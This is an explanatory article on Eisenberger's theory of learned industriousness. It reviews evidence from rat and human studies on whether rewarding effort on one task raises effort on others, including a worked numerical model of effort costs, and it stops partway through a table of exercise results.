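# Learned industriousness: whether rewarding effort on one task raises effort on others, in animals, people and AI systems

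## Effort, reward and the question of transfer

Learned industriousness is a psychological theory of why some people work harder than others. Two students may have equal ability and care equally about their studies, yet one works harder in course after course. Robert Eisenberger argued in *Learned Industriousness* (1992) that their histories of reward explain part of the difference. On his account, people whose hard work has regularly been rewarded become more willing to work hard in general, even on tasks unrelated to those that were rewarded.

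The idea that diligence comes from training is older than the theory of learned industriousness. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, wrote in 1930 that the work habits people form in youth were probably the most reasonable explanation of success in any field, and even of genius. Eisenberger, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, thought that Watson may have exaggerated for emphasis. He claimed only that reward for high effort explains part of the variation in diligence between people.

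*Effort* here means intensifying physical or mental activity to meet a demand, and the sensation that comes with it. A rat hauling a weight down a runway and a child doing long division are both making an effort. Following Daniel Kahneman, Eisenberger distinguished effort, which depends on what a person is doing, from the states that drugs or loud noise produce, which depend on what is happening to the person. *Learned industriousness* is a general readiness to work hard that comes from having been rewarded for high effort.

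Researchers agree that reward strengthens the behaviour it follows. The claim of transfer, that rewarding effort on one task raises effort on a different one, needs evidence.

### The conditioning terms

Reinforcement is the strengthening of a behaviour by a consequence that follows it. For example, a hungry rat that gets a food pellet when it presses a lever comes to press more often. The response ratio is the number of responses required for each reward, so a rat on a ratio of five must press five times per pellet. A ratio of one, where every response earns the reward, is called continuous reinforcement. Experimenters can demand more effort by raising the ratio, by requiring more force, speed or precision, or, with people, by setting harder problems.

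Extinction is the phase in which a response no longer earns its reward. For instance, the experimenter might disconnect the food dispenser and measure the rat's persistence by how long it keeps pressing the lever.

Something repeatedly paired with a reward can become rewarding itself, and this acquired quality is called secondary reward. For example, if a light comes on whenever food arrives, a rat will later press a lever just to switch on the light. Eisenberger explains industriousness by proposing that the sensation of effort can become rewarding in the same way.

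### The law of least effort

Eisenberger's proposal runs against a principle that Clark Hull, a leading learning theorist of his day, stated in 1943 in *Principles of Behavior*. If two or more sequences of behaviour take different amounts of work but have been rewarded equally well and equally often, the organism will "gradually learn to choose the less laborious" one. Hull called this the law of less work, though Eisenberger and many others call it the law of least effort. The psychologist Tsai had published a similar law in 1932, with the qualification that the animal must be able to tell the alternatives apart.

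Rats behave much as the law predicts. They adjust the force of their presses toward the minimum that the lever requires, and they generally choose the shorter of two runways and the lighter of two levers when the food is similar.

The law applies only when the rewards are equal. If a light lever and a heavy lever each pay one pellet, it predicts that the rat will settle on the light one. If the heavy lever pays two pellets, it makes no prediction. Eisenberger pointed out that animals and people seldom choose between two amounts of work for roughly the same return. Usually more work brings a larger return, and they have to decide whether the extra is worth it. Later theorists modeled this trade-off as weighing the value of the reward against the unpleasantness of the work. Eisenberger granted that these models predict performance well, but objected that they treat the unpleasantness of effort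 as fixed, when experience might change it.

The evidence behind the law consists of choices, many made by rats, and choices do not directly show how effort feels. In *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024) examined the feeling itself by pooling 170 studies from articles published in 2019 and 2020. The studies covered 4,670 people and 358 tasks, including simulated flights, surgical procedures and laboratory computer exercises. All used the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that people fill in directly after a task. One item asks how hard they had to work, and another asks how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. With both items on a scale of about 100 points, each extra point of effort went with 0.85 points more negative feeling (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). The analysis compared group averages, so it does not by itself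 show that a given person feels worse when working harder, although some earlier studies do show this.

Studies of choice also find that people tend to avoid mental effort. Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, cite the meta-analysis when they describe this aversion as a robust finding, though they also list possible exceptions. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026), in *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, review experiments with the N-back task, in which people watch a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. People will give up money, and even accept physical pain, to avoid the hardest levels. Otto and colleagues find no consensus on why effort feels costly.

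If a history of reward makes effort less unpleasant, as learned industriousness proposes, the link between effort and bad feeling should be weaker in people who have often earned rewards by thinking hard. David and colleagues had no record of people's past rewards, so their meta-analysis used four stand-ins: education, years of work experience, the match between a person's skills and the task, and the region where the study took place, since some school systems reward effort more openly than others. Education, work experience and skill match made no significant difference to the link.

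Those three null results count against Eisenberger's theory, but not by much. A university degree is a poor guide to whether someone was rewarded for effort rather than talent. The estimates were also imprecise. The strength of the link differed by 0.14 between university-educated samples and others, with a confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.61, so a sizeable difference in either direction is possible. Of the fifteen factors that David and colleagues tested, only continent mattered, with effort feeling somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia. They suggest that long hours of schoolwork might be responsible, which would fit Eisenberger's theory, but they cannot rule out that words like "effort" and "annoyed" have different connotations in different languages.

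In *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* (2026), Grund, Roelle and Schmid challenged the meta-analysis directly, arguing that its effort item measures how difficult a task is, not how intensely people think. They added that the pooled tasks may not have included any thinking that people chose to do, the kind in which theories of intrinsic motivation predict that more effort goes with less bad feeling.

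Some evidence supports distinguishing the effort a task demands from the effort a person invests. In the two studies reported in *Measuring subjective mental effort as an aversive and enjoyable phenomenon* (2025), 902 participants read demanding passages and then rated both. Demanded effort was associated with unpleasant feelings and mental depletion, while invested effort was associated with pleasant feelings and motivation. Effort and discomfort can also change differently during a single task. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both during a working-memory exercise. Changes in the two ratings correlated at only 0.46, and effort ratings tended to fall as the task went on while discomfort ratings rose.

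Eisenberger's theory requires effort to be distinct from its unpleasantness, because otherwise reward could not reduce the unpleasantness without also reducing the effort. The objection about self-chosen thinking applies less strongly to the experiments on industriousness than to a claim about thinking in general, because in those experiments the researcher sets the task and decides how much work it takes. It seems reasonable to presume that people and animals would rather avoid effort of that sort.

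### From one response to many

Psychologists knew long before Eisenberger that the pattern of past rewards affects persistence. An animal that has earned food for only some of its responses keeps responding longer after the food stops than one that has earned food every time. This partial reinforcement extinction effect surprised many people because fewer rewards produced a more durable habit.

The standard explanations, one of which is based on frustration, account for the effect well, and Eisenberger did not try to replace them. But they apply to a single response class, meaning a set of actions that an animal uses interchangeably to meet the same requirement, such as pressing a lever with the left or right paw. An industrious student persists at algebra and also rewrites the essay and prepares for the chemistry test. Explaining why a rat keeps pressing a lever that no longer produces a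 reward does not yet explain why the same rat should run harder in a runway. The same question now applies to AI systems, because developers train them by reward to finish long tasks, and this might strengthen persistence in general or only the behaviour that earned the reward.

### The layout of a transfer experiment

In the standard experiment, the researcher measures performance on one task (the *transfer task*), rewards high or low effort on another (the *training task*), and then measures performance on the transfer task again.

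Eisenberger, Carlson, Guile and Shapiro reported a clear example of transfer in rats in 1979. They first had rats press a lever for food on a variable-interval schedule, under which food becomes available after an unpredictable wait and the next press collects it. Once the rate of pressing had settled, they divided the rats into three groups. One group received food for every round trip in a runway, another for every fifth round trip, and a control group had no runway experience. All the rats then returned to the lever under the original schedule. Those that had made five trips per pellet now pressed faster than they had at baseline, and faster than either of the other groups. David and colleagues give a group size of five for a rat experiment of this design from the same year, so any single result of this kind rests on very few animals.

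Because some rats are livelier than others from the start, the researcher compares each group's performance with its own baseline. The rats did not press levers during training, so training cannot simply have strengthened lever pressing. If the two trained groups differ, five trips per pellet may have made one group more industrious, or easy food may have made the other lazier. Eisenberger's theory allows for both. The researcher can tell which happened only by comparing the trained groups with the untrained rats or with the baseline.

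Researchers may vary this design by running the transfer task without reward (extinction) to measure persistence, or by skipping the baseline and teaching the subject a new response after training. In studies of people, the training task is often a set of hard or easy problems, and the transfer task is something quite different, such as writing a short essay.

How much a result proves depends on how different the two tasks are. *Near transfer* is a change that appears on the same or a similar task without reward, and *far transfer* is a change on an unrelated one. Running and lever pressing are unrelated as movements, but a hungry rat does both for food, and a sceptic could fairly say that they are more alike than a spelling list and a career.

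### Why the experiments need yoked controls

Requiring more effort nearly always changes something else too. A rat that must run five times for each pellet also waits longer between pellets. A student given hard anagrams also fails more often than one given easy anagrams. Either difference might alter later behaviour even if effort has no effect. Experimenters can control for this with a *yoked control*, a subject that gets the same pattern of rewards or failures as a paired subject but does not face the requirement under study. The rival explanation being tested determines what the experimenter has to match.

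Rats that must run more for each pellet also wait longer for food. In a 1989 study by Eisenberger and colleagues, some rats earned each pellet by running once or five times, while yoked rats sat in the same runway and received free pellets at the same intervals. The researchers then tested whether the rats had become more willing to press a heavy lever for a larger reward. Only the rats that ran five times per pellet had, and the longer wait for food cannot explain the change, because yoked rats that waited just as long did not become more willing.

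Rats that must press a lever hard make many presses that are too weak to count, so they make more presses per pellet than rats with a light lever. A later difference between the groups could therefore come from the extra presses instead of the extra force. In 1979 Eisenberger and his colleagues controlled for this by pairing the animals. Whenever a high-force rat made a press that was too weak, they added one press to the number its low-force partner had to complete.

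Success and failure are harder to match. In a 1980 experiment, Eisenberger and Leonard gave one group of college students complex anagrams. They paired each of these students with another, who received a simple anagram wherever the first had succeeded and an unsolvable one wherever the first had failed. The two students in each pair therefore had identical records of success, but only the first had succeeded through hard thinking.

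In Eisenberger's description, low effort went with success and high effort with failure for the yoked students, so they could have learned that trying hard does not lead to success. A gap between the groups could therefore reflect their discouragement as much as their partners' industriousness. However, the experiment also included students who had only read the words that the anagrams spelled. The students who had solved complex anagrams persisted longer than both comparison groups on a later set of unsolvable perceptual problems, so discouragement among the yoked students cannot be the whole explanation.

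## How rewarded effort is supposed to make later effort less unpleasant

Eisenberger proposed that different kinds of hard work produce the same unpleasant sensation of effort. If a rat regularly gets food after running hard, the sensation becomes less unpleasant, and the rat will then put up with more of it on other tasks, such as pressing a heavy lever.

### How the sensation of effort gains value

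Most parts of this theory already existed. Kenneth Spence, O. H. Mowrer and others had proposed that secondary reward guides behaviour, because animals are drawn to whatever they associate with reward, including the sensations their own actions produce. Eisenberger added the assumptions that effort is one of these sensations and that its value changes easily with experience.

Suppose a girl earns a token for every five spelling words she learns. This takes concentration, which she finds unpleasant, and each token arrives while that feeling is still fresh. After many tokens, the feeling of concentrating has gained some secondary reward value, which offsets part of its unpleasantness. Her teacher then gives her a page of arithmetic. Nobody has rewarded her for arithmetic, but it produces a similar feeling, and because that feeling now bothers her less, she works harder.

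She does not have to notice any of this. Eisenberger described the learning as classical conditioning, the process by which Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal for food, so the same account can cover rats and students. Effort only has to become less unpleasant, not enjoyable.

Rewarding easy work has the opposite effect. Eisenberger assumed that low effort already has some secondary reward value, because easy actions have often been rewarded in the past. Rewarding low effort adds to that value and reduces whatever value high effort had gained, while rewarding high effort reduces the value of low effort. On this account, a second girl who gets the same number of tokens for one word each becomes less willing to work hard, although her teacher may intend the tokens as encouragement.

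The reward has to follow effort. Waiting a long time for free food may be frustrating, but it takes little effort, so under the theory it should not make an animal more industrious. Pain and noise are harder to classify. Eisenberger thought that enduring them in pursuit of a goal could also produce a sensation of effort, because adapting to them takes active work. He was less sure about an animal that simply gets used to electric shocks, which would count only if the animal did so voluntarily and found it effortful. That is hard to check in a rat, which makes the theory hard to test on such cases.

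### Why different kinds of work must feel similar

A physical task can be made harder by requiring more responses, force, speed or precision, or a longer hold. For example, rats can learn to hold a lever down for longer or to keep the force of their presses within a narrow range. Mental tasks can be made harder in similar ways. A student may have to learn more words to earn each token, read faster, make fewer pronunciation errors or solve more complicated problems.

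Eisenberger assumed that all these demands produce sensations that are "similar, although not completely substitutable". The theory depends on the similarity, because if running and lever pressing felt entirely different, giving a rat food for running could change only how running feels, and the rat would be no more willing to press a heavy lever. If every kind of effort felt exactly the same, earning points for reading fast would increase a child's carefulness as much as her speed. Eisenberger expected it to increase both, but speed more, and he cited experiments with children that fit this.

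The assumption also makes the theory harder to disprove. Because Eisenberger did not say how similar the sensations are, wide transfer can be explained by their similarity and narrow transfer by their not being fully interchangeable. His theory predicts more transfer within one kind of demand than between kinds, but not how much transfer there should be.

The boldest part of the assumption is that mental and physical effort are similar. William James and William McDougall, two founders of modern psychology, had treated this as obvious. Eisenberger was more careful and granted that the similarity might be partly a metaphor, since people often describe inner states in physical terms. His best evidence came from studies of fatigue. Long bouts of mental arithmetic made students worse at detecting signals, and exhausting exercise made people worse at short-term memory, arithmetic and vigilance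 tasks.

These studies show that one kind of work can impair the other, but not that the two feel alike. The impairment also may not extend to people's choices. In *The Impact of Cognitive and Physical Effort Exertion on Physical Effort Decisions*, a pilot experiment, doing demanding mental work first did not make people less willing to accept physically demanding offers. But the experimenters had trouble producing distinct mental and physical fatigue, so this is weak evidence against the two feeling alike.

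Studies of choice are somewhat more favourable. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying subjective valuation of effort costs* compared a mental task with a physical one, each at six levels of difficulty. People turned down more offers as the work got harder, and this pattern did not differ significantly between the two tasks.

If the same feeling makes mental and physical work unpleasant, people who mind mental work less than others do should also tend to mind physical work less. *Major depression symptom severity associations with willingness to exert effort* estimated how much each participant minded each kind of work and found a correlation of 0.053 between the two, with a 95% interval from −0.240 to 0.345. That interval excludes a strong correlation in that sample but not a modest one, and other research has found a positive correlation. Eisenberger's assumption that the two kinds of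 work feel partly alike remains plausible, but nobody has established it.

### The amended law of least effort

Eisenberger accepted Hull's law and proposed an addition to it. After earning rewards for hard work, an animal still prefers the easier of two tasks with the same reward, but it minds the extra work less than before. It will therefore do more work for a larger reward.

So in this theory, industriousness makes people more willing to work for a reward, but it doesn't make them like work for its own sake. A student with a long history of rewarded effort would still take the shorter of two routes to the same grade. But if the longer route led to a better grade, she would take it for a smaller improvement than other students would.

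Models that weigh reward against work include a number for how unpleasant the work is. Eisenberger suggested that rewarding effort lowers this number for many activities at once. For example, in an economic model where animals give up leisure for food, an animal previously rewarded for effort would give up more leisure for the same amount of extra food.

### A worked example

The 1992 paper gives no equation, so what follows is only an illustration, with invented numbers. It imitates an experiment in which rats chose between two pellets for pressing a heavy lever and one pellet for pressing a light one. Let the value of an option be

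value = reward − a × effort

where reward is the number of pellets and *a* is how much the rat minds each unit of effort. The heavy lever takes 6 units of effort and the light one takes 1.

Suppose *a* starts at 0.25. The heavy lever is worth 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0.50, and the light lever is worth 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. The rat chooses the light lever and gives up a pellet to avoid the extra work.

Suppose training lowers *a* to 0.15. The heavy lever is now worth 1.10 and the light one 0.85, so the rat switches to the heavy one. The levers are no easier to press, and the rat values food no more than before.

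If both levers gave one pellet, the light one would still be the better option, by 0.85 to 0.10. This would hold for any value of *a* above zero, because the options would then differ only in how much work they take.

The rat chooses the heavy lever when the extra reward is greater than *a* times the extra effort. Here the extra reward is one pellet and the extra effort is 5 units, so the rat switches to the heavy lever once *a* falls below 0.20.

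To show how *a* might fall, let *w* be the secondary reward value that effort has gained after *n* pairings with food:

w = 0.12 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Then *a* is 0.25 minus *w*. Each pairing raises *w* by a tenth of the remaining gap between it and its ceiling of 0.12, so early pairings raise it most, as in many models of conditioning. After 17 pairings *w* is about 0.10, which brings *a* down to the 0.15 used above.

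| Pairings | *a* | Heavy lever, two pellets | Light lever, one pellet | Heavy lever, one pellet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | −0.16 |
| 17 | 0.15 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0.13 | 1.22 | 0.87 | 0.22 |

The rat first prefers the heavy lever after the sixth pairing. In the last column, pressing the heavy lever for a single pellet starts out worse than doing nothing, which has a value of zero, and becomes just worth doing after 17 pairings. A rat with no easier option would therefore start to work for a reward it previously ignored.

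The same arithmetic can explain persistence after the food stops, because a rat's expectation of food fades gradually. If the rat presses the light lever while the expected reward exceeds the unpleasantness of pressing, then at *a* = 0.25 it gives up when it expects less than one pellet in four presses, but at *a* = 0.15 it carries on until it expects less than about one in seven.

The straight-line cost of effort is a simplification. In *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort* (Klein-Flügge, Kennerley and colleagues, 2015), 23 people chose between sums of money offered for squeezing a handgrip for 12 seconds at different strengths. A model in which the cost is small for weak grips and rises steeply for stronger ones correctly predicted 84.0% of the choices. A hyperbolic model, in which the first increases in effort matter most, predicted 76.6%.

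*Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* sets out three common rules for how effort reduces the value of a reward (straight-line, parabolic and hyperbolic) and notes that the parabolic rule has tended to fit best when people squeeze a handgrip. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* supports subtracting a penalty for effort from the reward, as the example does. This fitted better than hyperbolic discounting for 17 of 20 people.

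If effort reduced an option's value along a curve rather than a straight line, the rat would switch levers at a different point. The prediction for equal rewards would stay the same, because it holds under any rule where more effort makes an option worth less.

The ceiling on *w* matters more, because if *w* could rise above 0.25, *a* would become negative and the rat would choose the heavy lever even when both levers gave the same reward. The example prevents this with a ceiling of 0.12. Eisenberger also ruled it out by saying that animals would still prefer the easier task, but nothing in the conditioning process explains why the acquired value must always stay smaller than the original unpleasantness. If people came to prefer hard tasks with no extra reward, that would contradict his amended law, though not necessarily the idea that effort gains secondary reward value.

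The example also shows how the theory differs from the ordinary benefits of practice. In *Training Willpower*, Audiffren, André and Baumeister (2022) distinguish two ways training could make people readier to exert themselves. Practice can reduce the effort a task requires, as when a runner gets fitter and finds the same pace easier. Reward can also raise the value of effort itself, and they place learned industriousness in this second category.

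In the equation, practice lowers how many units of effort a task takes. If the heavy lever took 4 units instead of 6, with *a* still at 0.25, its value would be 1.00 against 0.75 for the other lever, and the rat would choose it. But unless the practice had also made the rat stronger, it would have no more reason to work hard on a task it had never practised, whereas a lower *a* would affect every task that takes effort.

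### Whether rewarded effort comes to feel better

A rat or a student might choose harder work just from learning that it tends to be rewarded, without any change in how effort feels. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) looked more directly for such a change in 194 participants.

In the training phase, participants did 20 blocks of the N-back memory task at four levels of difficulty. The researchers estimated effort from the heart's pre-ejection period, the delay between the electrical signal to the heart muscle and the moment blood leaves the heart. This delay shortens as people exert themselves. One group earned a cent for every 0.2 milliseconds of shortening, without knowing the rule. Each person in the control group received the same payments as a member of the first group, but in random order, so their pay did not depend on their effort.

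Everyone then did 40 addition problems, half of them hard, with no pay and no feedback. Electrodes recorded the activity of the muscles used for smiling and frowning. Participants also rated how much they wanted to do each set of problems and how much they had liked solving each one.

The group that had earned money for effort showed about 12 percentage points more activity in the smiling muscle after hard problems, measured relative to the baseline for each problem. The difference after easy problems was smaller and not statistically significant. Kraus and colleagues concluded that effort itself had become rewarding.

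Their other results fit the theory less well. Activity in the smiling muscle did not differ between the groups before or during the problems, and activity in the frowning muscle did not differ at any stage. Ratings of wanting and liking did not differ either, and the statistical analysis strongly favoured no difference. If effort had become less unpleasant, the change would most likely appear while people were working or in what they said about it afterwards.

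Kraus and colleagues suggest that the timing of the effect reflects the training, in which people were paid only after each block and so learned to enjoy having worked hard rather than the work itself. That is possible, but Eisenberger's theory requires the work to become less unpleasant while people are doing it.

The extra smiling could also have been relief that a hard problem was over. Kraus and colleagues argue against this because, in the group rewarded for effort, participants with more activity in the smiling muscle on average also tended to like the hard problems more. But this analysis was exploratory, and it did not show that a given person preferred the particular problems that were followed by a smile. The study is some evidence that rewarding effort changes how people respond to it. It is much weaker evidence that effort becomes less unpleasant, though the training lasted only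 about 20 minutes.

*Breaking Procrastination Down* found that participants who received feedback as they completed parts of a task reported finding their effort more rewarding than other participants did, but did not report making more effort. This supports treating how much effort people make and how they feel about it as separate things. However, the study does not show people learning to find effort rewarding. The paper suggests that the feedback had probably revived associations between effort and reward that people had formed long before.

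### What the theory predicts

The theory makes these predictions, which experiments can test:

- After earning rewards for hard work, animals and people work harder on unrelated tasks, and they persist for longer when those tasks stop paying.
- Rewards for easy work have the opposite effect, even if the total reward is the same.
- Force, speed, precision and mental difficulty can all produce the effect, as well as the number of responses. Some of it should pass between physical and mental work.
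- Transfer is greatest when the new task makes the same kind of demand as the old one and the setting is similar.
- Longer and more varied training produces more transfer.
- Trained animals and people more often choose a larger reward that takes more work, but they still choose the easier task when the rewards are equal.
- Waiting longer for free rewards does not make anyone readier to work hard.

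## Experiments with rats

Rats are convenient for testing these predictions because an experimenter controls almost everything that has ever earned them food. Most early experiments tested persistence. Researchers rewarded the rats for one kind of work, taught them another, and then stopped the food.

### Persistence after the food stops

Wenrich, Eckman and colleagues (1967), in *A trans-response effect of partial reinforcement*, trained eight rats to run through an L-shaped maze for food pellets. Some rats got food after every run and others only after some runs (every fifteenth, according to Eisenberger). All the rats then learned to press a lever that gave a pellet for every press. When the researchers stopped the pellets, the rats that had earned food for only some of their runs pressed more before giving up. The lever had rewarded every rat in the same way, so the difference presumably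 came from the maze. But with only eight rats, one or two unusually persistent animals could have produced it.

In 1971 another psychologist, Rashotte, looked for the same effect in two experiments and did not find it. McCuller, Wong and Amsel (1976), in *Transfer of persistence from fixed-ratio barpress training to runway extinction*, thought that the way rats learn to press a lever might explain the conflict. Experimenters often teach pressing by rewarding the rat for moving toward the lever, then for facing it, then for touching it. During this training the rat makes many visits to an empty food cup, which may make every rat persistent, whatever it learned in the runway, and so hide a difference between the groups.

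McCuller and colleagues therefore reversed the order, so that the rats worked on the lever first and ran afterwards. In their first experiment, ten rats pressed a lever for food, and the number of presses required per pellet rose gradually to 100. Ten control rats sat in the same kind of chamber for equal periods with the lever withdrawn, and got the same number of pellets in their home cages. All 20 then ran down a straight runway once a day, for 12 days with food and 24 days without. During the days without food, the rats that had pressed the lever set off faster and ran faster along most of the runway. The difference was not significant near the goal.

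The control rats had never pressed a lever, so lever training itself might have had this effect, even without a high ratio. The second experiment therefore gave all 44 rats lever training, in four groups of 11. By the end of training, the groups had to press 10, 40, 80 or 120 times per pellet, and each rat earned four pellets a day. The groups later ran equally fast for food, but once the food stopped, the rats trained on higher ratios slowed down less.

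Eisenberger's review describes this research as a comparison of 15 presses per pellet with one, which matches neither experiment. The original evidence is stronger than his summary suggests, because chance is less likely to produce an orderly trend across four ratios than a difference between two groups. However, rats that had to press more for each pellet also waited longer for it, and the second experiment had no yoked rats to control for the wait.

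The transfer may also have depended on cues that the two tasks shared. McCuller and colleagues noted that the same person took each rat from its cage just before both tasks, so the rats may have learned to be persistent after that person handled them. This would make the effect strongest at the start of the runway, which was the only section where the groups differed significantly in the second experiment.

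Wong and Amsel (1976), in *Prior fixed ratio training and durable persistence in rats*, retested the same 44 rats after a two-month break. For eight days all the rats received a pellet for every ten presses, and for the next nine days pressing produced no food. During those nine days, the rats previously trained at 120 presses per pellet started pressing fastest, followed by those trained at 80, 40 and 10. Their average starting speeds were 0.40, 0.37, 0.33 and 0.25 per second, or about 2.5 seconds before the first press in the highest group and 4 seconds in the lowest. These differences were not significant in the standard analysis. Wong and Amsel relied instead on the order of the four groups, which was the one they had predicted out of 24 possible orders.

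The rats then returned to the runway, first with food and then without. The rats from the higher ratios again started faster, this time significantly, but speeds in the rest of the runway did not differ significantly. Eisenberger called the effect "quite resilient", which fits how readily the rats started but not how fast they ran.

Wong and Amsel also published the rats' speeds during the original lever training. Each increase in the ratio made the rats hesitate longer before starting, even on the first trial of the day, when they could not have been tired. The rats that hesitated most during training were therefore the most persistent months later. Wong and Amsel thought these rats had learned to keep going while expecting to be frustrated. Eisenberger's theory suggests the hesitation should shrink as food repeatedly follows hard work. It did shrink in the rats that stayed at 10 or 40 presses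 per pellet, but not in those that worked at 80.

Two other studies had rats run first and press a lever second, as Wenrich and colleagues had, but their results conflicted. In *Extinction of a continuously rewarded barpressing response following continuous or partial reinforcement* (Woods and Brooks, 1977), rats rewarded for only some of their runs later persisted significantly longer at pressing the lever, as Wenrich's rats had.

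Young, Favret and Keyes (1975), in *Resistance to extinction as a function of reinforcement schedule*, found no transfer of persistence from running to lever pressing in 64 rats. The rats ran down a runway to reach a lever that they could press for sucrose. Half found the lever after every run and half after only some runs. The researchers also varied whether every press or only some presses produced sucrose. When the sucrose stopped, how persistently the rats pressed the lever depended on how often their presses had been rewarded, not on how often their runs had been.

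In a runway experiment by Young and colleagues, rats did the opposite of what learned industriousness predicts. Among rats whose runs had been rewarded only sometimes, those that had earned sucrose for every press kept running longer than those that had earned it for only some presses. However, each trial included both running and pressing, so the rats had a good opportunity to learn how often each was rewarded. This makes the experiment a less direct test than one where training on the first task ends before the test on the second.

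All of these experiments varied how often a response was rewarded. The 1979 experiments by Eisenberger, Carlson, Guile and Shapiro instead varied how hard rats had to press a lever. The researchers first rewarded rats for every round trip in a runway, then gave each rat either a heavy lever or a light one. They paired the rats so that both partners made the same number of presses per pellet and differed only in how hard they pressed. When the rats returned to the runway, with no food available, those that had pressed the heavy lever made round trips at a substantially higher rate.

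Eisenberger also reported that the rats with the heavy lever did not take longer to earn their food. This rules out the two most obvious alternative explanations, the number of presses and the wait. Frustration is also less likely, because the partners had about as many unrewarded presses. The experiment is therefore better evidence for Eisenberger's theory than those that varied only the number of responses.

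### Work that still earns food

Persistence without food is an odd measure of industriousness, because a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food stops is wasting energy. Eisenberger and his colleagues therefore also tested rats on tasks that still produced food. In the clearest of these experiments, rats that had run five round trips per pellet later pressed a lever faster than they had before.

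The researchers ran a similar test with force. They first rewarded rats for round trips in a runway on a variable-interval schedule, until the rate of running settled. Some rats then pressed a heavy lever, some pressed a light one, and others had no lever training. When the rats returned to the runway, the heavy-lever group made round trips at a substantially higher rate than both other groups, running faster and pausing for less time between runs. In a follow-up, the advantage lasted through five test sessions.

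On a variable-interval schedule, extra trips bring food only a little sooner, so the rats trained on the heavy lever did considerably more work for a small gain, as the theory predicts for animals that mind effort less. They also outperformed rats with no lever training, so the difference between the heavy-lever and light-lever groups cannot be entirely due to easy food making the light-lever rats lazy.

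Eisenberger, Carlson and Frank tested whether the effect extends to a behaviour rats have not yet learned. They fed some rats for every lever press and others for every ninth, then rewarded both groups for round trips in a runway. The nine-press group ran at a higher rate. Because running was new to the rats, there was no baseline, so this experiment alone cannot show whether rewarding every ninth press raised the rate or rewarding every press lowered it. In a companion experiment, rats that had pressed for their food ran more than rats that had received free pellets or no pellets.

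In the same research, some rats did not have to press anything and just walked to the feeder, where they found either more or fewer pellets on each visit. Those that found fewer later ran more. This result is harder to interpret because these rats had walked more for each pellet, which fits a theory about effort, but they had also made more disappointing visits, which fits a theory about frustration.

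In a 1989 study, Eisenberger, Weier, Masterson and Theis tested whether rewarding rats for effort makes their later behavior harder to disrupt. Rats first ran either one or five round trips for each food pellet. They then pressed a lever for food while receiving occasional electric shocks, regardless of what they did. The shocks caused a smaller drop in lever pressing among the rats that had run five round trips per pellet.

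### Choosing the heavy lever

The worked example above is based on another experiment by the same four researchers. Rats chose between a heavy lever that delivered two pellets and a light one that delivered one. Each rat made eight choices a session, first as a baseline and again after the runway training.

The rats that had run five round trips per pellet chose the heavy lever far more often than before, and the preference lasted through all 12 test sessions. Choices did not change among the rats that had run one trip per pellet or the yoked rats, which got free food. Some of the yoked rats had waits as long as those that had made rats more patient in other experiments, but waiting did not make them more willing to press the heavy lever.

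This is the most persuasive of the rat experiments because the training and the test differed in two ways. The rats trained by running but were tested on levers, and the training demanded more repetitions while the test demanded more force. The rats also knew both levers well from the baseline sessions and had to sample both again during testing, so it is unlikely that they chose the heavy lever because running had taught them something new about its reward.

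The theory also predicts that a trained rat will still prefer the lever that is easier to press when both give the same reward. Eisenberger's review does not describe a test of this. Without one, the rats' choices do not show whether they mind hard pressing less or have come to prefer it.

In another part of the 1989 study, the rats first chose between a larger and a smaller amount of free food, and all came to prefer the larger. After the runway training, choosing the larger amount also brought periodic electric shocks. The rats that had run five round trips per pellet kept choosing the larger amount for 12 sessions, while the other groups switched to the smaller, safer one.

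Eisenberger counted this as another case of learned industriousness. But it supports his theory only if enduring shocks feels to a rat something like working hard, and he was unsure when it does. A rat that has learned to carry on despite anything unpleasant would behave the same way.

### Gnawing food through wire mesh

Laboratory rats usually eat either from the cage floor or from a hopper outside the cage, where they have to gnaw pellets through wire mesh. Few researchers thought the feeding method worth reporting. *Maintenance-feeding effort affects instrumental performance* (Eisenberger, Masterson and Over, 1982) tested whether it affects how hard rats work on other tasks. Eisenberger's 1992 review credits this study correctly in one passage but in another attributes it to Eisenberger, Masterson and Lowman, who wrote a different paper, about delayed rewards.

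The rats first ran down a runway for food 43 times. They then ate in their home cages for 9 or 27 days, either from the hopper or from the floor. Back on the runway, they made one run with food and 16 without. The hopper-fed rats ran faster than the floor-fed rats on the rewarded run. On the unrewarded runs, they were faster after 27 days of home-cage feeding but slower after 9.

The review reports only that hopper feeding increased running after 27 days and not after 9, and takes this as evidence that more training produces more transfer. It omits that the effect was reversed after nine days, when the hopper-fed rats were less persistent. Eisenberger's theory can explain a small effect or none at that point, but not why harder feeding would reduce persistence. The review cites a statistical interaction, meaning that the effect of the feeding method depended on how long it lasted, and the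 early reversal contributes to that interaction as much as the later advantage does.

The result after 27 days is still interesting, because gnawing has little in common with running and the rats ate and ran in different rooms. It also suggests that experimenters have less control over a laboratory rat's history of reward than they assume.

### Exercise without reward

Eisenberger's theory says that effort has to be followed by reward to make an animal more industrious. Laurence, Labuschagne and colleagues (2015), in *Regular Exercise Enhances Task-Based Industriousness in Laboratory Rats*, gave rats effort without any reward. For seven weeks, eight rats spent 20 minutes a day, five days a week, in a running ball. The experimenters made them run for four of those minutes, and the rats were free to stop for the rest. Eight control rats had a ball that did not move. Partway through those weeks,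 all 16 rats began a series of tasks that none of them had met before. The last task, with a lever, came after the exercise had stopped. These were the results:

| Task | Exercised rats compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Maze with two pellets on each side, five minutes a session | Made 32 runs a session against 29, not a significant difference |
| Maze with two pellets on one side and six on the other, 20 runs a session | Chose the six pellets more often |
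| The same maze with a 20 cm barrier in front of the six pellets | Climbed the barrier more often |
| Rubber toy with three pieces of fruit inside | Worked at it for longer and got more fruit out |
| Lever that the rats had to work out for themselves | Earned more food; seven of eight mastered the lever against three of eight, not a significant difference |

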